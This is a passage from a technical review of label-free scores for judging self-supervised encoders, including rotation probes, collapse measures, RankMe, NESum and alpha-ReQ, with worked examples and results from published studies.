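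These are among the highest correlations reported for any label-free score, but the pools were easy to rank. The models differed in their image alterations and training length, and ranged from good recipes to encoders trained briefly with a single alteration. Reed and colleagues address this by reporting a mean correlation of 0.978 among the stronger recipes, but there are only seven of these, and their ImageNet accuracies still range from 46.7% to 64.4%. Still, the recipe with the highest rotation score was the best one on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on ImageNet it reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best recipe.

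The contrastive loss did much worse in the same study. Among SVHN encoders trained with one alteration each, the best had a middling loss, so choosing the encoder with the lowest or highest loss would have missed it. Weak alterations give a low loss because they make the two views easy to match, but the encoder learns little from them. A search for alterations that minimised the loss produced encoders that reached 87.5% on CIFAR-10, below the 89.1% of the simple recipe the search started from.

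Searching for alterations that minimised the rotation error gave 91.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.4% on ImageNet, well below the best recipe. A shortcut in the search seems to be at least part of the cause, so the result is not clear evidence of a Goodhart effect. To save time, the search evaluated new alterations on an encoder already trained with others, and a search guided by real labels in the same way reached only 90.7% on CIFAR-10. The most successful search minimised the rotation error while maximising the contrastive loss, which favoured alterations that were hard but left the image recognisable.

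Reed and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.921 across three architectures, which seems to contradict the result for VGG19. One difference is that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained the whole network to predict rotations, whereas Reed and colleagues trained only a linear layer. A more flexible classifier can make up for poor features, and replacing the linear layer with a two-layer network lowered the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.966 to 0.904. All three architectures were also residual networks, which have skip connections, so the test did not include a network without them, such as VGG19.

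The rotation probe also depends on images having a right way up, so it would be of little use for microscope slides or many satellite images. Garrido and colleagues add that it is not a fair test of an encoder meant to ignore rotation, and that somebody still has to choose and train the extra classifier.

### Combining the loss with a measure of collapse

SimSiam's loss, unlike SimCLR's, has no term that pushes the features of different images apart. It can therefore fall either because the encoder predicts one view from the other more accurately or because the features have partly collapsed, leaving less to predict. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) tries to separate these two causes by measuring collapse directly.

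They compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_d of the features, which describe how far the features spread along each of d perpendicular directions. Their collapse score is the average, over i from 1 to d, of the share of the total held by the first i values:

AUC = (1/d) Σᵢ (σ₁ + … + σᵢ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d).

It is about 0.5 when all directions are used equally and 1 when only one is in use. For 22 SimSiam models, they fitted a straight-line formula that predicts linear-probe accuracy from this score, from the loss, or from both:

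| Predictor | Variance explained (R²) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Collapse score | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The loss and the degree of collapse trade off against each other, so either one alone is a poor guide. The loss is useful only for comparing models with a similar degree of collapse. In the fitted formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 at a fixed degree of collapse raises predicted accuracy by about 10.6 percentage points.

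All 22 models were ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 networks, trained on different amounts of ImageNet or with the images in different orders. The formula's weights also came from the labelled accuracies of those same models, so, as Garrido and colleagues point out, the method can't be used without labels as it stands. A developer with unlabelled data would have to take the weights from another data set and hope the same trade-off holds.

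Another option is to design a loss that already includes the trade-off. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) claim in *LeJEPA* that their method's training loss tracks downstream accuracy. That loss combines a term for matching views with a regulariser that controls how the features are distributed, so an encoder cannot lower it simply by collapsing. This plausibly makes the loss more informative for comparing runs of that one method. The shuffling argument still applies, though. If images exchange features as in the construction above, the views still match and the overall distribution is the same, so both terms keep their values while the classes are mixed up.

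### Speech models

Speech models give a clear example of a loss that misleads because the training task changes. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with BEST-RQ, a method that hides parts of a recording and trains the network to predict a code for each hidden part. The models differed in batch size and in how much of the audio they hid, from 40% to 80%. Hiding more makes the task harder and raises the loss, but it can force the network to learn more about speech. With almost nothing hidden, the network could reach a low loss by copying the simple formula that produces the codes.

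They computed several scores after 50,000 training steps and compared them with the errors the models made after 200,000. Two scores came from sorting the features into 1,024 clusters. Inertia measures how far points lie from their cluster's centre, and the Davies–Bouldin index compares the size of clusters with the distances between them. Lower values of both normally mean better clustering. The other two scores were versions of effective rank. RankMe-t sums the features of each recording over time, while global rank keeps every time step.

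The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The scores are compared with errors, so a negative correlation means that higher scores went with better models.

| Score at 50,000 steps | English speech recognition | Basque speech recognition | Speaker verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | −0.296 | 0.140 | −0.604 |
| Inertia | 0.692 | −0.378 | −0.027 |
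| Davies–Bouldin index | −0.840 | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| RankMe-t | −0.771 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| Global rank | −0.903 | 0.159 | 0.318 |

On English, the language of the training data, the rank and cluster scores were far better guides to performance than the loss. Models with a higher loss made fewer errors, the opposite of what would be expected. The Davies–Bouldin result was also reversed, as models with *worse* clustering on this index recognised speech better. Whetten and colleagues suggest that this is because the index gives worse scores when neighbouring clusters are close, although closeness may mean that the model uses its feature space efficiently. A developer without labels could not have known this and would probably have picked the models with the best clustering and the most errors.

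The advantage did not extend to the other two tasks. For speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, a higher rank went with slightly more errors. The fully trained models performed very similarly on both tasks, with only 2.8 points between the best and worst error rates on Basque, so there was little difference for any score to predict. The strongest correlations came from the first and last layers for speech recognition and from the middle layers for speaker verification, so which layer to use is another choice that is hard to make without labels.

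For English, a short recognition test on the half-trained models correlated somewhat more strongly with their final error rates (0.951) than the best label-free score did (0.903), but the test uses labels.

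## What do rank and spectrum scores measure?

Rank and spectrum scores use only the spread of a model's features, without the training loss or an auxiliary task. The features of many images form a table Z, with one row per image and one column per feature. The spectrum lists the singular values σ of Z from largest to smallest. Each value describes how far the features spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Under dimensional collapse, most of these values are close to zero.

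### Counting the directions in use

The ordinary rank of the table is the number of singular values above zero. Rounding errors make almost every value slightly positive, so a strict count is of little use for real features. Ignoring values below a threshold helps, but somebody has to choose the threshold. RankMe instead uses the effective rank, a smooth count that Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. Garrido and colleagues compute it in three steps:

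1. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them. The resulting shares pₖ add up to 1, like probabilities.
2. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.
3. Take the exponential, so that RankMe = exp(H).

If m directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the entropy is log m and RankMe is exactly m. For the singular values 1, 1, 1, 1, each share is 1/4 and RankMe is 4. For 10, 1, 1, 1, one share is 10/13 and the other three are 1/13 each. The large share contributes 0.202 to the entropy and each small share contributes 0.197, for a total of 0.794, so RankMe is about 2.2. The three weak directions together add only a little more than one to the count.

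NESum, the normalised eigenvalue sum, comes from He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*. It starts from the covariance matrix of the features, whose eigenvalues λ measure the variance along each direction, and divides their sum by the largest:

NESum = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / λ₁.

If the features have a mean of zero, each eigenvalue is proportional to the square of a singular value. The singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 therefore give eigenvalues in the proportion 100, 1, 1, 1, and NESum is 1.03. Squaring makes weak directions count for much less than they do in RankMe, so the two scores can rank a pair of encoders differently:

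| Singular values | RankMe | NESum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.03 |
| One 2 and seven 1s | 7.7 | 2.75 |
| Three 1s and five 0s | 3 | 3 |

RankMe puts the third encoder far ahead of the fourth, while NESum puts it slightly behind.

Stable rank, an older measure from numerical mathematics, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It equals NESum when the features have zero mean. The formula for stable rank in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) is missing a square, which would make the score depend on the scale of the features. In the paper's results, stable rank and NESum still rise and fall together, as they should.

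### The slope of the spectrum

α-ReQ measures how quickly the spectrum falls away. Its inventors, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, observe that in many trained networks the j-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to j^−α. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line,

log λⱼ = c − α log j,

so an ordinary linear regression can estimate α. A value of 0 means that every direction has the same variance, and a large value means that a few directions hold nearly all of it. Agrawal and colleagues claim that the best representations have an α near 1, where the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest. Values well above or below 1 should both be worse.

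If the eigenvalues of 2,048 features followed this law exactly, the three scores would be:

| Slope α | RankMe | NESum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 0.5 | 1,961 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,587 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 281 | 1.6 |

Here any one of the scores determines the other two, but they lead to different choices. Picking the highest RankMe or NESum would always favour a slope of 0 over a slope of 1, while picking by α-ReQ would favour a slope of 1. RankMe also changes little at the top of its range. In the table, reducing the slope from 0.5 to 0 raises RankMe by 4% but makes NESum 23 times as large.

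Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fits the spectra of features well when they have not collapsed, but fits those of collapsed embeddings badly because they have a plateau of large values followed by a drop. Tsitsulin and colleagues note that statisticians consider a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes an inaccurate way to estimate a power law. In their tests on ImageNet features, RankMe and stable rank came within 5% of their full values with 16,384 images. NESum needed 32,768, and α-ReQ did not get that close even with 65,536.

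### Why more directions might help

The argument for RankMe starts with what a linear probe can do. Write the labels as a table Y, with one row per image and one column per class, and put a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The probe's predictions form a table P of the same shape. By the Eckart–Young theorem, if P has rank R, its squared error satisfies

‖Y − P‖² ≥ σ²_{R+1}(Y) + σ²_{R+2}(Y) + …,

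where the terms on the right are the squared singular values of Y beyond the first R. A linear probe multiplies the features by a matrix of weights, and this cannot raise their rank. (A constant term can raise it by one.) Features of low rank therefore limit the fit, whatever weights the probe learns.

Suppose there are ten classes with 100 images each. The label table then has ten singular values, all equal to 10, and its squared entries sum to 1,000. A probe without a constant term on features of rank 3 has a squared error of at least 7 × 100 = 700. With features of rank 10, this lower bound is zero.

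Cover's theorem makes a similar point about classification. Take N points in R dimensions, with no special alignment between them, and label each one at random with one of two classes. The probability that a flat boundary through the origin can separate the classes is

2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, R−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For ten points, the probability is 2% in two dimensions, 50% in five and 98% in eight. Garrido and colleagues combine these results into a proposition: the best possible training accuracy of a linear probe increases with the rank of the features, and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

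High rank is therefore at most a necessary condition. Extra directions give the probe room to fit the labels, but they may contain nothing related to the labels. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation of α-ReQ, using a version of the shuffling argument described above for the contrastive loss. Randomly swapping features between images mixes up the classes but only reorders the rows of the table, so the singular values stay the same, and so do RankMe, NESum, stable rank and α-ReQ.

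The Eckart–Young bound shows that high rank is necessary for low squared error, but accurate classification doesn't require it, because a classifier is correct whenever the right class gets the highest output. For example, suppose the features of a set of images form ten tight clusters, one per class, spaced evenly around a circle. These features have rank 2, so the squared error is large, but a linear classifier whose weight vector for each class points towards that class's cluster gets every image right.

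The theorems also concern ordinary rank, while RankMe measures effective rank. Features with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and features with singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 both have an ordinary rank of 4, and a probe can fit the labels equally well with either, because it can multiply the weak directions by ten. But RankMe is 2.2 for the first set and 4 for the second. Garrido and colleagues point out that evenly spread features make a probe easier to train. This practical advantage is a good reason to care about the difference, but the theorems do not establish it.

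### From training images to new tasks

So far the argument covers only how well a probe can fit its own training images, using the embeddings. A developer wants to know how the representation will do on new images, and often on a different data set. Garrido and colleagues bridge this gap with three assumptions, which they check on their own models:

- Linear probes do not overfit, so higher training accuracy goes with higher test accuracy.
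- Better performance of the embeddings goes with better performance of the representations.
- Models whose embeddings have a higher rank on the training data also have a higher rank on the new data.

The third assumption held very well. Ranks on ImageNet had correlations above 0.99 with ranks on other image sets, although the correlation was weaker for StanfordCars, a set of car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

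RankMe uses the embeddings to predict how the representations will perform. Its second assumption, that the two improve together, is less well supported than the first. Garrido and colleagues describe the link as almost monotonic, but their detailed results include a clear exception. When they raised SimCLR's temperature from 0.05 to 0.2, accuracy on StanfordCars fell from 22.8% to 11.5% using the embeddings but rose from 42.5% to 55.2% using the representations.

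### How well RankMe chose hyperparameters

The study covered 110 models, five training methods and eleven data sets. The methods were SimCLR, VICReg (which matches views and penalises correlations between features), two variants of VICReg, and DINO (which matches views through a layer of learned clusters). All the encoders were ResNet-50 networks, and most trained for 100 passes through ImageNet. One data set, Food101, is uninformative because every model scored almost exactly 75.0% on it.

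To choose hyperparameters, Garrido and colleagues varied one setting at a time and kept the run with the highest RankMe. The average loss of under half a percentage point mentioned earlier comes from comparing this run, in nine such searches, with the ImageNet oracle, the run with the best labelled accuracy on ImageNet. The largest loss was 1.4 points, in the search over SimCLR's temperature:

| Temperature | RankMe (embeddings) | ImageNet accuracy (representations) |
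|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 123 | 59.5% |
| 0.07 | 197 | 63.5% |
| 0.10 | 314 | 67.1% |
| 0.15 | 299 | 68.5% |
| 0.20 | 221 | 68.3% |
| 0.30 | 128 | 67.5% |
| 0.40 | 72 | 66.4% |

Both columns rise and then fall, and RankMe peaks in roughly the right region. But its ordering of the runs is far from perfect. Spearman's rho is 0.57, and the run with the lowest rank beats the run at temperature 0.05 by seven points. Choosing by RankMe loses little, partly because several temperatures near the best one work almost equally well.

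A random pick would also have done fairly well in some searches. In the search over VICReg's covariance weight, which controls how strongly the training objective penalises correlated features, a random pick would have lost 1.5 points on average, while RankMe lost 0.4. In the temperature search, a random pick would have lost 2.7 points. RankMe clearly helps, but an average loss of under half a point is less impressive than it sounds because a random pick would have lost so little.

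α-ReQ did worse in the same study. In one search over VICReg's learning rate, measured on the embeddings, it selected a model with 36.2% accuracy, while RankMe and the oracle both selected one with 59.7%. That model's embeddings had an effective rank of only about 100, so they had partly collapsed. Garrido and colleagues warn that results for α-ReQ on embeddings need care, because this is exactly where the power law fails to fit. But α-ReQ also did badly when they applied it to the representations, as its inventors intended. In the same learning-rate search it selected a model with 59.5% accuracy, against 68.2% for RankMe and 68.6% for the oracle.

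α-ReQ had an even larger loss, 36 points, in a search over SimCLR's weight decay, but that figure is probably misleading. The encoder it selected did about as well as the others on the remaining data sets, which suggests a problem with the ImageNet probe rather than the encoder.

The results were similar when a small neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier replaced the linear probe, but more mixed with fine-tuning. When SimCLR was fine-tuned with labels for 1% of ImageNet, choosing its temperature by RankMe gave 30.9% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the best available temperature. Choosing by a linear probe on all the ImageNet labels gave only 31.3%, so much of the gap comes from evaluating by fine-tuning instead of a linear probe.

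A further experiment is closer to the situation of a developer without labels. Garrido and colleagues trained models on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with 8,142 classes, and compared choosing hyperparameters with RankMe to choosing them with labels from ImageNet. For VICReg's covariance weight, the setting chosen with RankMe reached 36.9% accuracy on iNaturalist, and the one chosen with ImageNet labels reached 35.6%. For SimCLR's temperature, RankMe led to 27.1% and the ImageNet labels to 28.6%. RankMe is competitive with ImageNet labels here, but two searches are too few to settle which is better.

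### Where the highest rank was not the best

VICReg's covariance weight affects rank very directly, since penalising correlations pushes the features to spread over more directions. These are seven of the twelve settings in that search:

| Covariance weight | RankMe | ImageNet | iNaturalist | StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 102 | 63.9% | 34.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 374 | 65.7% | 37.0% | 55.8% |
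| 1 | 1,088 | 67.3% | 38.3% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 1,443 | 68.0% | 38.7% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 1,809 | 68.2% | 38.4% | 55.7% |
| 8 | 1,921 | 67.9% | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| 16 | 1,938 | 67.8% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

On StanfordCars, accuracy peaks at a rank of 1,088 and then falls by nearly eight points. The run with the highest rank is the worst of all twelve, behind even the run with a rank of 102. This is unlikely to be chance, because accuracy falls at every step after the peak and a repeat of the run at weight 4 came within 0.2 points of the original. Choosing a run by ImageNet labels would have helped only partly, giving 55.7% on StanfordCars.

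Garrido and colleagues take the StanfordCars result as a sign that high rank is only a necessary condition, and link the result to the dataset's small number of classes. That link seems doubtful. Their proposition predicts that training accuracy will level off, not fall, once the rank exceeds the number of classes. And iNaturalist has more classes than the encoder has features, yet accuracy on it also peaks well below the highest rank. A more likely cause is that a heavy penalty on correlations puts less relative weight on matching the two views during training.

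Garrido and colleagues also warn of degenerate solutions at full rank, where RankMe is close to its maximum and no longer separates good runs from mediocre ones. When they varied the weight VICReg gives to matching views, four settings had ranks between 1,938 and 1,945 and accuracies from 64.1% to 67.9%. The run with the highest rank had an accuracy of 66.7%. They treated the four as tied and chose the setting just before the rank starts to fall, which happened to be the most accurate of them. In a search over SimCLR's learning rate, the same rule chose a run half a point less accurate than the best one, which had the highest rank. So the method still involves some judgement about which ranks count as equal.

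Comparisons between methods are much less reliable, and Garrido and colleagues advise against them. The best SimCLR run had a rank of about 300 and an ImageNet accuracy of 68.5%. The best DINO run had a rank of 524 and reached 72.4%, while the highest rank in the study, 1,945, belonged to a VICReg run with 66.7%. Picking the run with the highest RankMe across all the methods would therefore have given an accuracy 5.7 points below that of the best DINO run. DINO's training also used six extra small crops of each image, a difference that can't be inferred from its rank.

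The choice of hyperparameters probably favoured RankMe. For each method, Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly influence rank, such as the temperature and the loss weights. They also varied the learning rate and weight decay, but used the same image alterations throughout the main study. The SimCLR experiments showed that colour distortion and blur can change accuracy by several points, and this study doesn't show whether RankMe would have found good values for them. Later tests on I-JEPA and on 260 public vision models are harder in other ways.

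### The case for a moderate slope

Agrawal and colleagues had reason to expect the best slope to be near 1. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques have a spectrum that falls at about this rate, and these brain areas support many different tasks. A theorem about linear regression with infinitely many features also shows that, up to logarithmic factors, a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well only if the slope is 1. The condition may be looser for real encoders, which have finitely many features.

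Their two theorems have opposite implications for the best slope. With N training examples, the time that gradient descent needs to fit a linear model grows as N^α, where α is the slope, so steep spectra make training slow. For 10,000 examples, going from a slope of 1 to a slope of 2 multiplies the estimated time by 10,000. Shallow spectra raise the upper bound on the prediction error, which grows with the share of variance outside the leading directions. With 1,000 directions, the share outside the top ten is 6% at a slope of 2, 61% at a slope of 1 and 92% at a slope of 0.5. However, a high upper bound doesn't mean that the actual error is high. Together the theorems support a compromise between steep and shallow spectra, but they don't show that the best slope is 1.

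Much of the experimental evidence comes from comparing layers inside trained networks. Agrawal and colleagues measured the slope and linear-probe accuracy at several depths in nine networks from three families, all trained on ImageNet with labels. On STL-10, the correlation between slope and accuracy was −0.922 among features with slopes above 1. ResNet-50 networks trained with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods also tended towards a slope of 1 in their deepest layers.

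These results support α-ReQ less strongly than the correlation suggests. Deeper layers had better accuracy and slopes closer to 1, so depth alone could produce the correlation. Developers need to know which finished network is best, but the comparison does little to show this because the deepest layers of all the networks had slopes near 1.

A more relevant test used Barlow Twins, a method that matches views while pushing the correlations between different features towards zero. Agrawal and colleagues varied the strength of that push, the width of the projector and the learning rate, and trained on two sets of small images. Their plots show a clear relationship between slope and accuracy, while the training loss was no help in predicting accuracy. But their procedure for choosing a model needs labels, because it runs linear probes on the models whose slopes fall within a range and uses the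 results to narrow the range for the next batch. This can save a lot of computing, since measuring the slope on ImageNet took about 4 minutes and a probe took 58. Without any labels, the developer has to trust that the right slope is near 1.

Garrido and colleagues looked for this pattern in their own models and found no clear link between accuracy and the slope of the representations. Accuracy did tend to improve as the slope of the embeddings fell towards 0. The disagreement may come partly from measuring different outputs of the network. He and Ozay show that Barlow Twins can produce nearly whitened embeddings, meaning that they spread almost evenly over many directions, while the spectrum of the representations still falls steeply.

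The original evidence for NESum also favours a middle value. He and Ozay introduced NESum as a measure of how whitened the features are. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10, using projectors of one to five layers and a range of penalties on correlated features. For every projector depth, linear-probe accuracy first rose and then fell as the representation's NESum increased. However, Tsitsulin and colleagues found that high NESum went with high accuracy among more than 1,000 networks trained with labels, while RankMe was not predictive for those networks.

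He and Ozay then changed the spectrum directly. Their method, PostMan-Pat, rescales a trained encoder's directions so that the eigenvalues follow a chosen slope, without altering the directions. With labels for only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or five images per class, steeper slopes raised the accuracy of a Barlow Twins encoder by up to four points, but steep slopes lowered accuracy when all the labels were used. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, a tuned slope improved accuracy from 55.0% to 56.2%.

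This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the encoder stayed the same and only its spectrum changed. It also fits a theoretical result used by He and Ozay, in which extra labels reduce a simple predictor's error more slowly when the spectrum is steep. In one version of the theory, 100 times as many labels cut the error by a factor of 100 at a slope of 1, but only by a factor of 10 at a slope of 2. A steep spectrum can then be better with few labels and worse with many, so the best value of a spectrum score depends partly on how many labels the later task will have.

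## Can a score rise while the representation gets no better?

He and Ozay changed an encoder's accuracy by rescaling its directions. A few lines of algebra show that the same rescaling can also give a rank score almost any value without making the best possible linear probe better or worse.

### Rescaling the features

Let Z be the table of features, with one row per image, and let a linear probe predict ZW + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. Multiply the features by any invertible matrix A, and replace the weights W with A⁻¹W. The predictions are the same:

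(ZA)(A⁻¹W) + b = ZW + b.

Because A is invertible, every linear probe on the old features has a counterpart on the new ones that makes the same predictions, and vice versa. The best accuracy a linear probe can reach is therefore the same for both sets of features on any task.

Suppose four images have the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second feature is positive for dogs and negative for cats. Both singular values are 2, so RankMe is 2, the highest value possible with two features. Dividing the second feature by 100 changes the singular values to 2 and 0.02 and lowers RankMe to 1.06. A probe that gave the second feature a weight of 1 now needs a weight of 100, but it still gets all four images right.

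If d features have full rank, multiplying them by a suitable invertible matrix can make all the singular values equal, which gives a RankMe of d, or shrink all but one, which brings RankMe arbitrarily close to 1. For 2,048 features, one singular value of 1 and 2,047 of one millionth give a RankMe of 1.03. Rescaling can also change NESum and the slope that α-ReQ measures. An invertible map cannot reduce a singular value to exactly zero, because that would destroy information.

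Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, derive a formula that shows why the probe is unaffected. In the notation used here, with centred features and labels, the lowest squared error is

‖Y‖² − ‖UᵀY‖²,

where Y is the label table and the columns of U are the features' left singular vectors, which describe how the images are arranged along each direction. The singular values do not appear. The best probe depends only on U, while RankMe depends only on the singular values.

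Tsitsulin and colleagues reach the same formula and propose coherence, a label-free score based on the singular vectors. An invertible map does not change the coherence of full-rank features. But coherence was the least stable score in their tests. Even on a sample of 65,536 ImageNet images, it was less than half its value on the full training set.

### Why the spectrum still matters in practice

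Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, argue that a measure meant to indicate transfer accuracy should ideally be unaffected by invertible maps, because these maps leave the linear-probe loss unchanged. (Their own measure meets this condition, but it needs labels.) They state the result for a loss that can include a penalty on large weights, but it holds only without the penalty. With the penalty, an invertible map can change the loss, which partly restores the argument for spectrum scores.

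A least-squares probe with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights recovers only a share σ²/(σ² + λ) of the label pattern along a direction with singular value σ. If λ is 1, that share falls from 80% for the original second feature to 0.04% after the feature is divided by 100. The probe would still classify the four images correctly, but in a real training set a slight chance correlation between the labels and the first feature would outweigh such a weak signal.

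Nearest-neighbour probes depend on distances, which the rescaling also changes. Suppose the labelled images are a dog at (1, 1) and a cat at (−1, −1), and a new photograph of a dog has the features (−0.8, 0.9). The new photograph is closer to the dog, but dividing the second feature by 100 leaves it much closer to the cat than to the dog.

Rescaling also affects training by gradient descent, which fits the strongest directions first. Suppose the step size is just large enough to fit the strongest direction in one step. With equal singular values, that step also fits the second direction. After the second singular value is divided by 100, halving the error along its direction takes about 6,900 steps, so a probe that stops training early will barely fit it.

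*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the point about gradient descent to argue that measures for comparing networks should not ignore scale. It shows that networks trained from different random starting points have representations that vary most in similar directions, which suggests that scale carries information. It also proves that a similarity measure unaffected by every invertible map cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent features as there are images. An unregularised probe has the same weakness, because with that many features it can fit any labels perfectly.

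So the spectrum can affect the accuracy of the probes people use in practice, but a higher rank isn't necessarily better. A weight penalty lowers accuracy when the task depends on weak directions and raises it when those directions contain only noise, and you can't tell which is the case from the singular values alone.

### Adding noise

Rank can also rise because an encoder adds directions that contain nothing useful. Suppose a representation has ten independent features of equal variance, all useful for a task. Now append 90 features of pure random noise, independent of the images and of each other. With enough images to estimate the spectrum well, the scores are:

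| Noise features added | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to a useful feature | RankMe | NESum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| 90 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Adding noise features raises RankMe tenfold when the noise is as strong as the useful features, even though the noise contains no information. Noise with a hundredth of the useful features' variance still raises it more than fivefold. NESum changes little when the noise is weak, but it is just as vulnerable to strong noise.

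With unlimited labelled data, a probe would learn to give the noise no weight, and accuracy would be the same as before. With few labels, the noise does harm. Suppose the task is to predict a number that depends linearly on the ten useful features, plus random error with a variance of 1. For p normally distributed features and n training images, an unregularised least-squares probe has an expected squared error of 1 − p/n on its training images and 1 + p/(n − p − 1) on new ones:

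| Training images | Training error, 10 features | Training error, 100 features | Test error, 10 features | Test error, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 6.26 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

With 120 images, the probe does far better in training on the noisy representation but far worse on new images. Garrido and colleagues assume that linear probes do not overfit, which is reasonable here with 10,000 images but not with 120. The strength of the noise does not affect this probe, because weakening the noise is another invertible rescaling. A penalty on large weights would help when the noise is weak.

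Thilak and colleagues use the same example, a representation with independent noise attached, to motivate LiDAR, which aims not to count the noise directions. They point out that some training objectives could encourage such directions. For example, random embeddings would satisfy VICReg's penalty on correlations but be useless for any task. Arputharaj and colleagues also expect effective rank to detect collapse reliably but to measure quality poorly.

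A real encoder's features usually depend on the image, so its useless directions are rarely pure noise. They are more likely to encode something irrelevant to the task, such as the grain a camera's sensor leaves in a photograph. Grain doesn't help identify animals, but it could be very useful for identifying which camera took the picture.

### A different task, a different order

Suppose encoder A records an object's colour but not its pose, and encoder B does the reverse. A is better for sorting cars by colour, and B is better for working out which way they face. A label-free score computed on a fixed set of images gives each encoder one number, whatever the later task, so whichever encoder it ranks first, the ranking is wrong for one of these tasks. Improving the score cannot fix this, because the correct order depends on the task, which the score does not take into account.

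Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, created such a pair by training the same network on ImageNet with different alterations. One version saw only cropped and flipped views, and the other saw only changes of colour and blur. They then measured how similar each network's features were before and after various changes to an image, where 1 means that the change had no effect:

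| Change to the image | Trained on crops and flips | Trained on colour and blur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Hue | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Conversion to grey | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Each network had learned to ignore the kind of change it saw in training. The network trained on crops and flips was better at estimating an object's colour, and the one trained on colour and blur was better at estimating its pose. The network trained on the standard mix of alterations recognised objects well but underperformed on pose-related tasks.

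Ericsson and Gouk found that simply combining the features of differently trained networks gave good results on all their tasks. This suggests one case where a ranking can hold for every task. If a linear map can recover all of encoder A's features from encoder B's, then with enough labels a linear probe on B does at least as well as one on A for any task. With few labels, B's extra features can still cause overfitting, as in the noise example. In most pairs, though, each encoder probably has features that a linear map can't recover from the other's.

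In those cases, ranking the encoders requires an assumption about which tasks are likely. Suppose encoder A is 90% accurate on colour and 50% on pose, while encoder B is 60% accurate on colour and 85% on pose. A has the higher expected accuracy if more than about 54% of future tasks concern colour. A developer who cares about the worst case would choose B whatever the mix of tasks, because its lowest accuracy is 60% and A's is 50%.

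Patel and Balestriero turn this idea into a formula. They take a reference model and assume that two images i and j are more likely to share a label if the reference model gives them similar features. The probability is 1/(1 + exp(−Kᵢⱼ/T)), where Kᵢⱼ is that similarity and T controls how closely the tasks follow it. A model's expected score is then

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ / (1 + exp(−Kᵢⱼ/T)),

where Mᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images in the model under test. This requires no labels for the images. Patel and Balestriero also give a formula for how much the score varies between tasks, and they found that models with a better average tended to vary less. Both figures correlated with the results of linear probes on tasks drawn at random from the same assumed distribution, though not perfectly.

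The formula also shows that models can't be ranked without an assumption about tasks. As T grows, every probability approaches one half, so all ways of grouping the images become equally likely. The similarities M are centred and so add up to zero, which means every model's expected score approaches zero. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In Patel and Balestriero's comparison, EfficientNet came out best, ahead of more modern vision transformers. But the reference model was also an EfficientNet, so the assumed tasks may have favoured similar models.

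### Twelve thousand models and no labels

The largest study of this problem in unsupervised learning concerns disentangled representations, which give each underlying factor of an image, such as an object's size or position, its own number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that these representations cannot be identified from the images alone, even though the target is fixed in advance.

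For a simple case of their theorem, suppose a program draws squares whose size and brightness are set by two independent random numbers, x and y, each following the standard normal distribution. Define u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. These are also independent standard normal numbers, so a program that started from u and v could draw exactly the same squares with the same frequencies. Someone who sees only the squares cannot tell which pair the program used. A representation that separates the numbers in one pair mixes up those in the other.

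The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors above one, and to distributions other than the normal. Infinitely many alternative sets of factors always fit the data equally well, even though each alternative factor depends on all the true ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data doesn't help, because the images have the same distribution under either set of factors. Rank and spectrum scores would not help in this example either, because going from x and y to u and v only rotates the features, which leaves every singular value unchanged.

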